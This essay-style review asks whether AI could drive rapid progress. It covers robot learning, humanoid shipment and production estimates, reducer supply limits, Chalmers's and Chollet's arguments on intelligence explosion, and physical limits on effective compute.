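The perplexity of OpenAI's models, which measures how well they predict text, has recently improved faster than its earlier trend. But two broader measures, the ECI and another index, the MCI, show no such change, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article. METR suggests that models may differ in how much they gain from writing more text as they work on a problem, so a model could become much better at predicting text without a similar improvement on difficult tasks. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and until someone tests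 it, the improvement in perplexity is weak evidence that OpenAI's overall progress has accelerated.

### Discoveries in public records

Researchers have also looked for acceleration by counting discoveries that anyone can check. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate of discovery. An earlier METR project separated the improvements made by people from those made by AI agents in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

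Such records don't depend on a company's willingness to publish its data, and they measure results instead of activity. But a rise in discoveries can have other causes. If more people search for security flaws, they will find more of them even if their tools are no better. The records are also least complete for the discoveries that matter most here, because AI companies usually keep their best training methods secret. A company could be improving its algorithms much faster for months before any public list showed it.

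## What robots can do and how fast they can be built

Robots would have to do most of the manual work that goes into new robots, chips and power stations before the physical feedback loop could begin, and they are a long way from that. They have become much better at handling objects since 2025, but developers mostly test them on a few familiar tasks, and only a minority of new humanoids appear to go to factories and warehouses.

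### How robots learn

Older factory robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed. Many newer robots run a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction such as "fold the shirt" into motor commands. Developers start with a model already trained on text and pictures from the web, then train it to control a robot. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys several ways to do this.

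Robot models usually learn first from demonstrations, in which a person steers a robot through a task by remote control and the model learns to predict the movements the person chose. π0, a model from Physical Intelligence, learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data. A thousand people steering a thousand robots could record that much in ten hours, but variety is harder to get. In tests of an early model called RT-1, the diversity of the data mattered more than the amount. A successor to π0 coped better with unfamiliar homes because it had also learned from other robots in other places.

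Video of people at work is cheaper to collect than robot data. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 learned from 20,000 hours of video filmed from the worker's point of view. Video shows what a hand does, but not which motor commands would make a robot do the same, so developers still need some robot data to connect the two. Simulation is another cheap source of training data. Qwen-VLA, which can handle objects and navigate, used 7.2 million simulated movement sequences.

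Robots can also improve through practice. In a method called RECAP, a second model estimates how well a task is going. If the robot pulls a sleeve and the shirt ends up closer to folded than the second model predicted, that action gets a high score, and the robot learns to prefer similar actions. It also learns when experts step in to correct some of its mistakes. Physical Intelligence used RECAP for folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. On the hardest of these tasks, the robots got more than twice as much done in the same time and failed about half as often.

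Robots at work can supply training data for the next model. In February 2026, Physical Intelligence and its customer Weave reported on robots folding laundry, partly at a customer's site. After the companies added data from Weave's robots to the model's early training, the robots missed 42 per cent fewer grasps and needed half as many human interventions per load. This small feedback loop gives companies a reason to put robots to work before they are very good.

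Most of these models have little or no memory. They react to what the cameras show at that moment, which makes long jobs with many stages difficult. Kadam and Parsa also review evidence that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

### Results from 2026

Some of the highest success rates come from the start-up Generalist. Its GEN-1 model, released in April 2026, averaged 99 per cent on six tasks, according to The Robot Report. The company's previous model averaged 64 per cent, and models that learned each task from scratch averaged 19 per cent. GEN-1 folded T-shirts 86 times in a row, serviced robot vacuum cleaners more than 200 times and packed blocks more than 1,800 times. A robot with a 99 per cent success rate would have about a one in 70 million chance of succeeding 1,800 times in a row, so GEN-1 must have packed blocks much more reliably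 than its average suggests. But Generalist ran these tests itself, on tasks it chose, and says it is still at an early stage.

Research papers report lower figures. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), a robot that had only imitated demonstrations succeeded, on average, in 43.4 per cent of attempts across four tasks. After it practised with feedback from a model that predicts what will happen next, the average rose to 75.1 per cent. It succeeded every time on one task and less than half the time on another.

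*LM-X* (2026) covers seven tasks on four kinds of robot, with 20 trials of each task. The new model had an average success rate of 73.5 per cent, compared with 50.7 per cent for GR00T N1.7, after both had trained on the same demonstrations of those tasks. Both papers also tested Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model, which scored 61.4 per cent in one and 36.4 per cent in the other. This difference is a good reason not to compare success rates from different laboratories.

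Small failure rates add up over a long job. Suppose a job has 50 steps and the robot can't recover from a mistake. If it succeeds at each step 99 per cent of the time, it finishes the job about 60 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent a step it finishes 95 per cent of the time, and at 75 per cent it almost never finishes. A robot that detects and corrects mistakes does much better, so recovery may matter as much as getting each step right.

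### The missing sense of touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, argued in September 2025 that video can't teach robots to use their hands as people do. Brooks has built humanoids since the 1990s, and now runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so it competes with the humanoid makers. The argument runs as follows:

1. Humanoids make economic sense only if they can take over human jobs as they are, which requires human-level dexterity.
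2. Human dexterity depends on touch. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, roughly 1,000 of them in each fingertip, and the muscles have their own sensors for force and stretch.
3. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already had good ways to record them that kept what people need in order to understand them.
4. Nobody has an equivalent way to record touch, store it and play it back.
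5. Companies that train robots on video are therefore leaving out the data that matter most.

Brooks cites an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are numbed, she fumbles and drops matches, and takes about four times as long. The experiment shows that touch helps a great deal, but she still lights the match. A robot that took four times as long as a person could still be worth having if it were cheap and worked all night. But the woman had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips, and could still feel forces in the rest of her hand.

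Remote-controlled demonstrations have some of the same gaps. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, points out that the operator usually feels no force at the wrist, has no sense of touch and can do little with the robot's fingers except open and close them. He estimates that the robots are accurate to within one to three centimetres. That is accurate enough for folding towels, which may be why so many companies show their robots folding laundry.

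Holson also proposed a "Humanoid Olympic Games" of household tasks, such as spreading peanut butter, washing a greasy pan and putting a key in a lock. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence tested its robots on some of these tasks. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, robots beat the test within months, although Holson had thought home robots were 15 years away.

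The best reply to Brooks is that robots can learn from practice as well as from video. A robot can discover which grip works from whether the shirt ends up folded, even if nobody has recorded what the grip feels like. GEN-1's long runs are strong evidence that robots can do useful handwork without a human sense of touch. They don't show that robots can match people at manual work in general, which is what the humanoid companies promise. Small errors matter little in folding, packing and sorting, and a robot may learn one of these tasks without getting better at threading a cable through a crowded cabinet.

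Brooks also thinks better data are possible. In one method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed beside it. The robot hand copies the person's fingers and records what it touches, while the person feels some of the force at the joints. If touch is the obstacle, companies could collect such data on a large scale, though they would also need robot hands with sensors tough enough for factory work. Brooks expects the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

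### How many humanoids there are

Estimates of how many humanoids companies shipped in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two:

| Who counted | Area | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | World | about 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | World | more than 22,000 |
| A Chinese industry body | China only | more than 40,000 |

The first two estimates are fairly close, and most of the difference between their totals comes from the figures for AgiBot and Unitree, the two largest makers. Smart Analytics Global, as reported by GDN Online, estimates 8,400 robots from AgiBot and 5,900 from Unitree. Counterpoint Research (2026) estimates about 9,700 from AgiBot and more than 7,000 from Unitree.

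The Chinese figure is much harder to explain. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of the industry body said China's 40,000 robots were 97 per cent of the world total, but that the body didn't disclose how it counted them. The gap between robots built and robots sold seems too small to explain it, since Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and recorded sales of 5,215. Timing doesn't explain it either, because Counterpoint's worldwide total was still only about 38,000 after nine months, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* (2026).

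The industry body most likely used a broader definition. Morgan Stanley's forecast for China counts only sales to outside customers and leaves out prototypes, trials and robots that makers keep for themselves, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). A count that included these could be far higher. The term "humanoid" is also used loosely. Counterpoint's list, for example, includes a maker whose two-armed robot for heavy loads moves on wheels. Until the industry body publishes its method, around 20,000 for the half-year is the safer figure. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 for the whole of 2026, about three times as many as in 2025.

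### Robots that ship and robots that work

Counterpoint estimates that more than 60 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research or collecting training data. Another 19 per cent were for jobs such as guiding visitors. About 4,000 robots went to manufacturing (13 per cent) and logistics (5 per cent) combined.

Other sources give industry a larger share. TechNode (2026) reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 per cent of shipments, but "commercial" could include robots that entertain shoppers. An HSBC analyst estimates that about half of China's demand comes from factories. Humanoids in factories may also be there for trials or to collect data, so none of these shares measures how many robots do work that a person would otherwise be paid to do.

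Agility Robotics provides some of the best evidence, because it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 and had to publish its accounts. Its humanoid, Digit, lifts plastic boxes from mobile robots onto conveyors in GXO's logistics warehouse in Georgia. Agility had sales of $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million in 2025 (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $174,362 (Nexithon Technologies, 2026, *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger*). Agility plans to rent out its next model for about $8,500 a month, and at that price $174,362 would pay for three or four robots for six months.

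Agility's robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours, about as many as 32 full-time employees work in a year. The company refers to nine customer sites, but Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI* describes "deployment commitments across nine customer facilities", so some sites may not have robots yet. The German manufacturer Schaeffler says three of Agility's Digit robots work in its American plants, while Agility's slides list eight.

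Digit moved 100,000 totes in about 17 months at the GXO warehouse. 钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the accounts, puts this at 196 a day, roughly what one skilled worker could move in a shift. Agility's slides list three robots there, which would make about 65 totes a day each. The average includes any days when the robots stood idle or had few totes to move, so it doesn't show how fast they work. Neither Agility nor GXO has published an hourly rate.

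Whether the robots save money depends on their speed. A Digit that works 20 hours a day, every day, costs about $14 an hour to rent, compared with about $30.50 for a worker, so it is cheaper if it works at more than 46 per cent of a person's speed. At a fifth of a person's speed, it would cost 2.3 times as much as a person for the same work. GXO's chief executive says the company hasn't yet made a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years.

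GXO will nevertheless use Digits at two more warehouses from early 2027, and has signed a letter of intent for up to 1,000 robots from another maker, Apptronik. Agility also has an order worth more than $300 million for 1,000 of its next model, but the order comes from a single customer with ties to the company and depends on Agility meeting milestones. Agility had built only about ten of these robots by November.

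Alex Zhou, the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that customers worldwide installed about 20,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that the number working is in the low thousands. This is one person's estimate, but it fits Counterpoint's breakdown and Agility's accounts. Humanoids currently contribute almost nothing to the world's physical production.

### Making millions of robots

If robots suddenly became good enough for most manual work, it would take years to make enough of them. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, find that robot production has recently doubled about every three years on average. The average hides large differences between types:

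| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |

The three-year figure is close to the simple average of these five doubling times, so it describes drones and vacuum cleaners better than humanoids or arms. Denain and Rivière doubt that humanoid production will keep doubling every six months. Doubling production is much easier from a few hundred robots than from half a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing.

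One estimate of how much a surge in demand could speed up robot production is based on earlier surges. American production of fighter planes was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it, so the yearly multiplier became about 2.2 times as large. In the most comparable cases, it became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. A similar change would let production of four-legged robots double every five to eight months and production of established types of robot every 10 to 16 months. Demand for robots that could replace most manual workers might be stronger than demand for any of the products in these earlier surges. But wartime governments could also speed up production by ordering car factories to make tanks.

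Building new factories would cause the first delay. In China, a robot factory could open in six to nine months with unlimited money, although 10 to 12 months is normal. In most Western countries it would take two years or more, but converting an existing car plant might take only six to ten months. Much of this time goes into installing precision equipment, testing it and working out the production process. To make ten million humanoids a year, the world would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, with 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

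That estimate relies partly on Agility's factory in Oregon, which has a target of 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière assume the factory could reach 60 per cent of that target, although it was making only 150 to 500 robots a year. The assumption is plausible because it implies that the factory would make about as many robots per square foot as car factories make cars.

Parts would cause the second delay. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful, but high-precision reducers are not. A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint that gives up speed for force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy arm. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid needs six reducers of the planetary type, and the world makes about three million of those a year:

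3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

A second type, the cycloidal reducer, sets the same limit. Even this limit is optimistic, because it assumes that every reducer goes into a humanoid. Production, at 50,000 humanoids a year, is already a tenth of the limit and would reach it after a little over three doublings.

This limit can rise, because reducers are far easier to make than chips and Chinese manufacturers are investing heavily in them. Existing plans should roughly double supply by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. With strong demand, supply could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. More dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current design has about 50 motor-driven joints in each hand, and if most makers chose hands that complex, each robot might need three times as many reducers. If Brooks is right that humanoids need much better hands,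 they will also be harder to mass-produce.

Denain and Rivière then suppose that demand surges at the end of 2027. They consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. To reach the plausible range from 50,000 in 2026, production would have to double every six or seven months for four years.

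These estimates assume that ordinary people manage and staff the factories. They don't account for robots helping to build more robots, which could make later growth much faster. Denain and Rivière expect this to matter only after companies are using many capable robots.

### Eleven doublings

Suppose robots can one day do most physical work, and the world wants 100 million humanoids a year, somewhat more than the number of cars and trucks it makes now. From 50,000 a year, that takes 11 doublings:

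50,000 × 2¹¹ = 102,400,000

| Time for production to double | Time to reach about 100 million a year |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.5 years |
| 1 year | 11 years |
| 3 years | 33 years |
| 8 years | 88 years |

The starting rate matters much less than the doubling time. If the Chinese count is right and the true rate is 80,000 a year or more, the higher start saves less than one doubling. A tenfold error in the starting rate would change the number of doublings needed by little more than three.

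Agility plans to grow more slowly than robot makers would in an industrial explosion. It hopes to have about 800 of its new robots at work in 2027, 7,000 by 2030 and up to 25,000 by 2035. The number would double about once a year until 2030 and then about every 2.7 years. A company that expected robots to do most physical work by 2030 would probably plan to make far more of them. However, Agility might grow faster if its robots suddenly improved, and its plan doesn't limit the rest of the industry.

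### Arms, specialised machines and chip factories

An industrial explosion doesn't depend on humanoids, because robots that don't need legs or a sense of balance already do profitable work in factories. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts five million industrial robots in use, most of them arms that weld, lift or assemble. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, about 12 times the number of humanoids that Counterpoint expects companies to ship in 2026.

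There is also room for many more robots. Factories worldwide have 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees, while South Korea's have 1,066. If every country matched South Korea, the world would have about seven times as many industrial robots, with no new inventions. But South Korea makes a lot of cars and electronics, which suit robots unusually well, so other countries may not get that far with today's machines.

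Better control models could make arms useful for more jobs, because the same software can run on many kinds of robot. Physical Intelligence trained its control model π0 on single arms, pairs of arms and arms on wheels. Robots do best at narrow tasks. Nexithon Technologies describes a factory trial in which a humanoid called the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, and cut the time to make a seat-belt part from 18 seconds to 12.9. Work this narrow doesn't need a humanoid, so arms and specialised machines that each do one task could take over much of the work of making motors, reducers and robots long before any single robot could do everything a mechanic does.

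Chip factories are already among the most automated workplaces. Machines process the silicon wafers and carry them between tools, but people do most of the other work. Construction crews put up the building and fit its pipes, ducts and cables, and technicians install, align and repair the chip-making tools. In data centres, electricians and pipefitters connect the power and cooling, while technicians mount the servers, plug in cables and replace failed parts.

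This work is very different from folding 200 boxes in a row because the technician often works in a cramped space, the task changes from day to day, and a mistake can ruin expensive equipment. Builders could avoid some of the difficulty by having factories assemble wiring and cooling into ready-made modules, since factory work suits robot arms better. Repairs to chip-making tools would be harder to automate this way, because technicians have to do many of them where the tools stand.

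## Would faster AI research produce superintelligence?

Even if robots learned to build chip factories and the supply of chips multiplied, AI wouldn't necessarily exceed people in nearly all intellectual work. Both automation views depend on a further step, in which gains in AI research carry over to law, medicine, politics and every other field. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) finds it quite plausible that AI would far surpass today's experts soon after it took over all AI research. Philosophers and AI researchers debated this step long before AI could do any research.

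### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. People will eventually build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
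3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.

The case for premise 2 is that developers will probably create AI by a method they can keep improving. Machine learning is one such method, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Copying a human brain into software might not be, since making the copy more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Today's AI comes from machine learning, so this premise looks fairly safe, at least for abilities that developers can measure.

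Premise 3 depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every system is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, the 49th in the series is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who designed the first. But if the first gain is 10 per cent and each later gain is half the one before, the series levels off about 21 per cent above human intelligence.

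Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He argues that the difference in their ability to design things was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. This is weak evidence, because Turing built on the work of other mathematicians and engineers, and the example doesn't show that a machine slightly better than Turing would have designed another that was better by the same margin. In a 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers wrote that the argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and regretted that none of the 26 commentaries had focused on it.

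The same reply parodies the thesis by applying it to teachers. If people could train a superteacher, better than any existing teacher, the superteacher could train an even better one, and the resulting "teaching explosion" would leave current education far behind. Nobody expects this, partly because teachers have to work with their pupils' existing brains. The designer of an AI system can change its memory, speed and way of learning, which makes the thesis more plausible for machines than for teachers but doesn't show that it is true.

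The estimates of r, the returns to research effort, are the nearest thing to a test, but they mostly measure efficiency, not intelligence.

### The choice of scale

The thesis can be true on one scale of ability and false on another. Ord gives the example of chess ratings, which rise by 400 points each time the odds of beating a given opponent multiply by ten. Suppose a chess program starts with a rating of 2,000 and each new version gains 400 points. The gains shrink as a percentage of the rating, from 20 percent to 17 to 14, but measured by the odds of winning, each version is ten times as strong as the last.

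Chalmers accepts that the argument fails on some scales and asks for one that roughly matches our ordinary judgements of intelligence. Researchers don't agree on such a scale, and some doubt that there could be one. Chalmers therefore offers a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and another that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If large enough gains in programming ability always bring some gain in scientific reasoning, an explosion in programming ability brings an explosion in scientific reasoning.

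This version is easier to defend because researchers could measure each ability. It also shows how limited an explosion might be. If programming and negotiation are largely unrelated abilities, AI could become extremely good at writing programs without getting much better at negotiating a peace treaty. Chalmers replies that the self-improving system doesn't have to negotiate well itself, as long as it can build a system that does.

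### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, rejected the whole picture in an essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to solve particular kinds of problems. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days.
2. It develops only with a suitable body, upbringing and culture. Children who grow up without human contact don't acquire language.
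3. Most of what people can do depends on books, tools and institutions outside the brain. People with very high IQs therefore don't have correspondingly great power over the world.
4. It takes a whole civilisation to create human-level AI, so no single AI system could design a better one by itself.
5. Civilisation has been improving its own tools for a long time, and its progress has been roughly linear.

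The most detailed answer is MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It begins with a theorem that Chollet cites, according to which no method of solving problems beats random chance across all possible problems. Most of those possible problems have no pattern at all, whereas the real world is full of patterns. Laplace's rule, a formula for predicting coin flips, illustrates the difference:

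chance of heads = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 151 ÷ 227, or about 67 per cent. A rule that always predicts 73 per cent is perfect for a coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time and bad for most others. Laplace's rule does almost as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it also works on every other biased coin. People are more general than Laplace's rule, because they would notice a sequence that repeats heads, tails, tails. Generality comes in degrees, and a machine could be more general than people, though the coin example doesn't show how much more generality would be useful.

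MIRI answers the argument about culture with AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed all human Go players after three days of playing against itself, without studying human games. But Go has exact rules and an undisputed winner, so the program could learn everything it needed by playing. Language models are a better reply to Chollet. They learned from enormous amounts of human writing, which supports the claim that intelligence depends on culture, but they also show that developers can give a machine much of that culture. Chalmers similarly told other critics in 2012 that if bodies and culture are essential, designers can build them in or simulate them. The claim that AI systems are specialised in extremely narrow tasks was fair in 2017 but is now out of date.

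Chollet's remark about IQ has a similar weakness. Human brains are all about the same size and speed, so differences between people are weak evidence about a mind that runs a thousand times faster. Likewise, humans build rockets even though the smartest chimpanzees don't.

The dispute about linear progress is more evenly balanced. MIRI objects that the world economy has grown exponentially, but broadly agrees that science has recently advanced at a steady pace, which it blames on the way people organise science. Chollet gave a different explanation in an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*. He said that recursive self-improvement is real, but that when one part of a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck. Even Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, AI might progress only 50 times as fast. Bottlenecks are a good reason to expect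 a smaller or slower explosion than Good imagined, but they don't show that machines will stop near the human level, since an economy or a science that grows steadily can still advance a very long way.

### From checkable tasks to everything else

Some results from late 2026 go beyond what any person had achieved. In November, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. The researchers first marked several of its answers wrong, but then discovered that those answers were right and the model had found errors in the human solutions.

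AI is much less reliable at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, the model that solved 98 per cent of the physics problems.

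People have to judge the freelance projects, unlike proofs and physics calculations, which are either right or wrong. The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent is therefore good evidence that AI also improves at work that can't be tested automatically. The reason for the rise is less clear. Skills learned in mathematics and coding, such as planning and noticing mistakes, may have carried over, or developers may have trained their models on similar projects.

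Modest improvements can also produce a large jump in scores on this kind of test. Suppose a project has ten parts and fails if any one of them is poor. An agent that does each part well 69 per cent of the time completes about 2.5 per cent of projects. If that rises to 92 per cent, it completes a little over 40 per cent. If real projects are like this, the failures may come from a few weak points that developers can fix. But even a perfect score would show only that AI matches one professional on each project, which is far below superintelligence.

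*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that nobody can rank minds on a single line from less to more intelligent. Excellent performance at one type of task therefore doesn't show broad ability, and a system that fails at something obvious may still have outstanding general intelligence. On this view, the physics result shouldn't make anyone confident that AI would be a skilled diplomat, and a botched freelance project doesn't cast doubt on the proof.

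An AI system that was superhuman at AI research might find ways to train other systems on tasks that are hard to check. For example, it could train a model to predict which of two legal arguments experienced judges would prefer, then use those predictions to train an AI lawyer. This might produce a lawyer as good as the best human lawyers, but going far beyond them is harder, because the judges may not recognise an argument that is better than any they know. Real outcomes can sometimes be used instead, such as whether a forecast comes true or a patient recovers, but this feedback can take years.

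A rapid rise in a measured ability would therefore not be enough to show that superintelligence was near. Ord's example is METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. If the time horizon became infinite, AI would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test, but AI could still be worse than people at learning from a few examples, being creative or continuing to learn on the job.

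### Does superintelligence need a body?

Chollet's argument about bodies raises the question of whether a system must act in the world to become superintelligent, and the separate question of whether a superintelligent system must act in the world to be useful.

Today's AI became expert at mathematics without a body, so at least some superhuman abilities don't require one. Other abilities depend on information that can't be obtained by thinking alone. Ord thinks even a perfect reasoner would have to perform experiments to gain knowledge, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or the behaviour of other agents. If nobody has measured how a new drug affects the liver, a superintelligence might guess better than any pharmacologist, but it would still be guessing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore predicts that AI will speed up mathematics, computer science and computational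 biology the most, and particle physics and drug development less.

Whether a system counts as superintelligent depends on what it is compared with. Human experts also have to wait for laboratory results, so a system that consistently drew much better conclusions than the best chemists from the same results could reasonably be called superintelligent in chemistry. Genewein and colleagues' definition is harder to meet, because it requires the system to finish perhaps ten times sooner than a large group of experts. Software alone could achieve that speed for a mathematical proof but probably not for a clinical trial.

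MIRI argues that an AI system might need some experience of the world without needing much. If it took three days to learn to control an octopus's body, the delay would hardly matter. This is a good reason not to treat every physical requirement as a serious obstacle, but it doesn't establish how much experience each task needs. Testing a medicine whose side effects appear after five years would take at least that long.

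Epoch AI thinks forecasters have neglected the question of how quickly a superintelligence could change the world. Forecasters have studied how capable AI might become much more carefully than how hard particular technologies are to build. Epoch AI suggests imagining a billion AI systems, each at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, and estimating how long they would need to build a specific technology, such as machines that assemble things molecule by molecule. If they could do it within a few years, so could a billion smarter systems. Otherwise, people who disagree about the future would at least know which abilities to argue about.

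Theory can get far ahead of practice. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could take a rocket into space, 41 years before a rocket got there. A superintelligence might do many such calculations correctly in a week, but someone would still have to build the technology. Epoch AI also admits that it chose its examples from theories that succeeded.

Machines may also matter before superintelligence arrives, because they make the chips that AI runs on. In two of the three scenarios that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, AI becomes significantly superhuman only after long delays and industrial expansion. In those scenarios, a system in a data centre would need factories, even though it wouldn't need a body of its own.

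### How far the loops could run

Progress could stop because nothing is left to improve. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how far each feedback loop could raise effective compute before this happens:

| Source of growth | Possible increase | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 10¹² | 10¹² |
| Better chip technology | 10⁶ | 10¹⁸ |
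| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | 10⁵ | 10²³ |
| More chips, using all the sun's energy | a further 10⁹ | 10³² |

The software estimate starts from the human brain, which performs about 10²⁴ calculations in a lifetime of learning. Forethought assumes that training the first AI as capable as the best people will take about 10²⁹ calculations, so an AI that learned as efficiently as a brain would need 100,000 times fewer. Better learners than the brain are probably possible, because people spend little of their lives studying and the brain evolved by blind search. Forethought allows a further factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ for this, which brings the total possible improvement in efficiency to between 10⁹ and 10¹⁵, with a midpoint of 10¹² on a logarithmic scale.

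Physics limits how efficient chips can become. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which allows at most 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. If one calculation erases about ten bits, a perfect conventional chip could do 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule. Today's chips do about 10¹³, so they could become roughly three million times as efficient. With the present type of chip, an improvement of only about 200 times seems possible.

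The estimate for chip production assumes that AI's share of the world's electricity could grow a hundredfold, from 0.1–0.3 per cent to 10–30 per cent. Solar power on Earth could provide about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures, and the two increases together give a factor of 300,000. Collecting all the energy the sun emits would multiply that by another billion, but would require building on a scale that nobody has seriously planned.

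If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, progress could continue for 23 years with the Earth's energy, or 32 with the sun's. By Davidson and colleagues' conversion, that is roughly 8 to 11 jumps like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, if further increases in effective compute keep bringing similar gains.

The software estimate is the most important for a software intelligence explosion, but it is also the least certain and may already need revising. Kaplan reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. If an AI as capable as the best people needed only that many, it would be 100 times less efficient than the brain at learning, instead of 100,000 times. The remaining room for software improvement would then fall from a factor of 10¹² to 10⁹, because developers would already have made some of the possible gains. The limit itself would not change.

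Chollet describes the ceiling differently. He sees intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into new abilities, so increasing it is like making a ball rounder, and at some point the ball is nearly perfect. He treats speed and memory as separate from intelligence, and they could keep growing. Forethought's numbers suggest that the human brain is still far from maximum efficiency, but they measure how much calculation learning takes, while Chollet is concerned mainly with how much experience it takes. People may be much closer to the limit on one than on the other.

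High physical limits remove the objection that nothing could be much more intelligent than people. Chalmers also thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the maximum possible intelligence. But Ord lists several things that could stop progress well below those limits, including the best that neural networks can do, the data available for training, and flaws in the system that started the process. Two intelligence explosions could therefore stop at very different levels. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is that people, or the machines themselves, will choose not to build the next system.

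### Superhuman in some fields, in most, or just numerous

Rapid automation of AI research could end in at least three different ways, and people often call all of them superintelligence.

AI could be superhuman in some fields and ordinary in others. It is already superhuman at chess and Go, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that it is becoming so at mathematics. Programming and AI research could follow, because much of the work can be tested quickly. An intelligence explosion of this kind might transform every subject that depends on calculation while AI remained a mediocre negotiator or manager.

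AI could also become superhuman in most fields, as the definition of superintelligence requires. That would require the gains to spread to work that is hard to check, either because the same abilities are useful everywhere or because AI researchers found new ways to train for it. The Remote Labor Index suggests that AI is catching up with people on such work. There is no comparable evidence yet that AI goes far beyond people once it has caught up.

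Or there could be a very large number of AI workers about as capable as human experts. Genewein and colleagues would count millions of these, working at many times human speed, as a superintelligence. Chalmers takes a similar view of a system that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. Hundreds of AI geniuses would have to work about 160 million times as fast as people to do this. The project also had to produce uranium and plutonium in enormous factories, and faster thinking alone could not have reduced that work to a second.

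A less extreme workforce might still fall short of superintelligence, because having more workers doesn't always make up for a lack of ability. MIRI cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online under the guidance of four chess masters. AI workers would share information far better than those players could, but if none of them could think of the winning move, adding more would help little.

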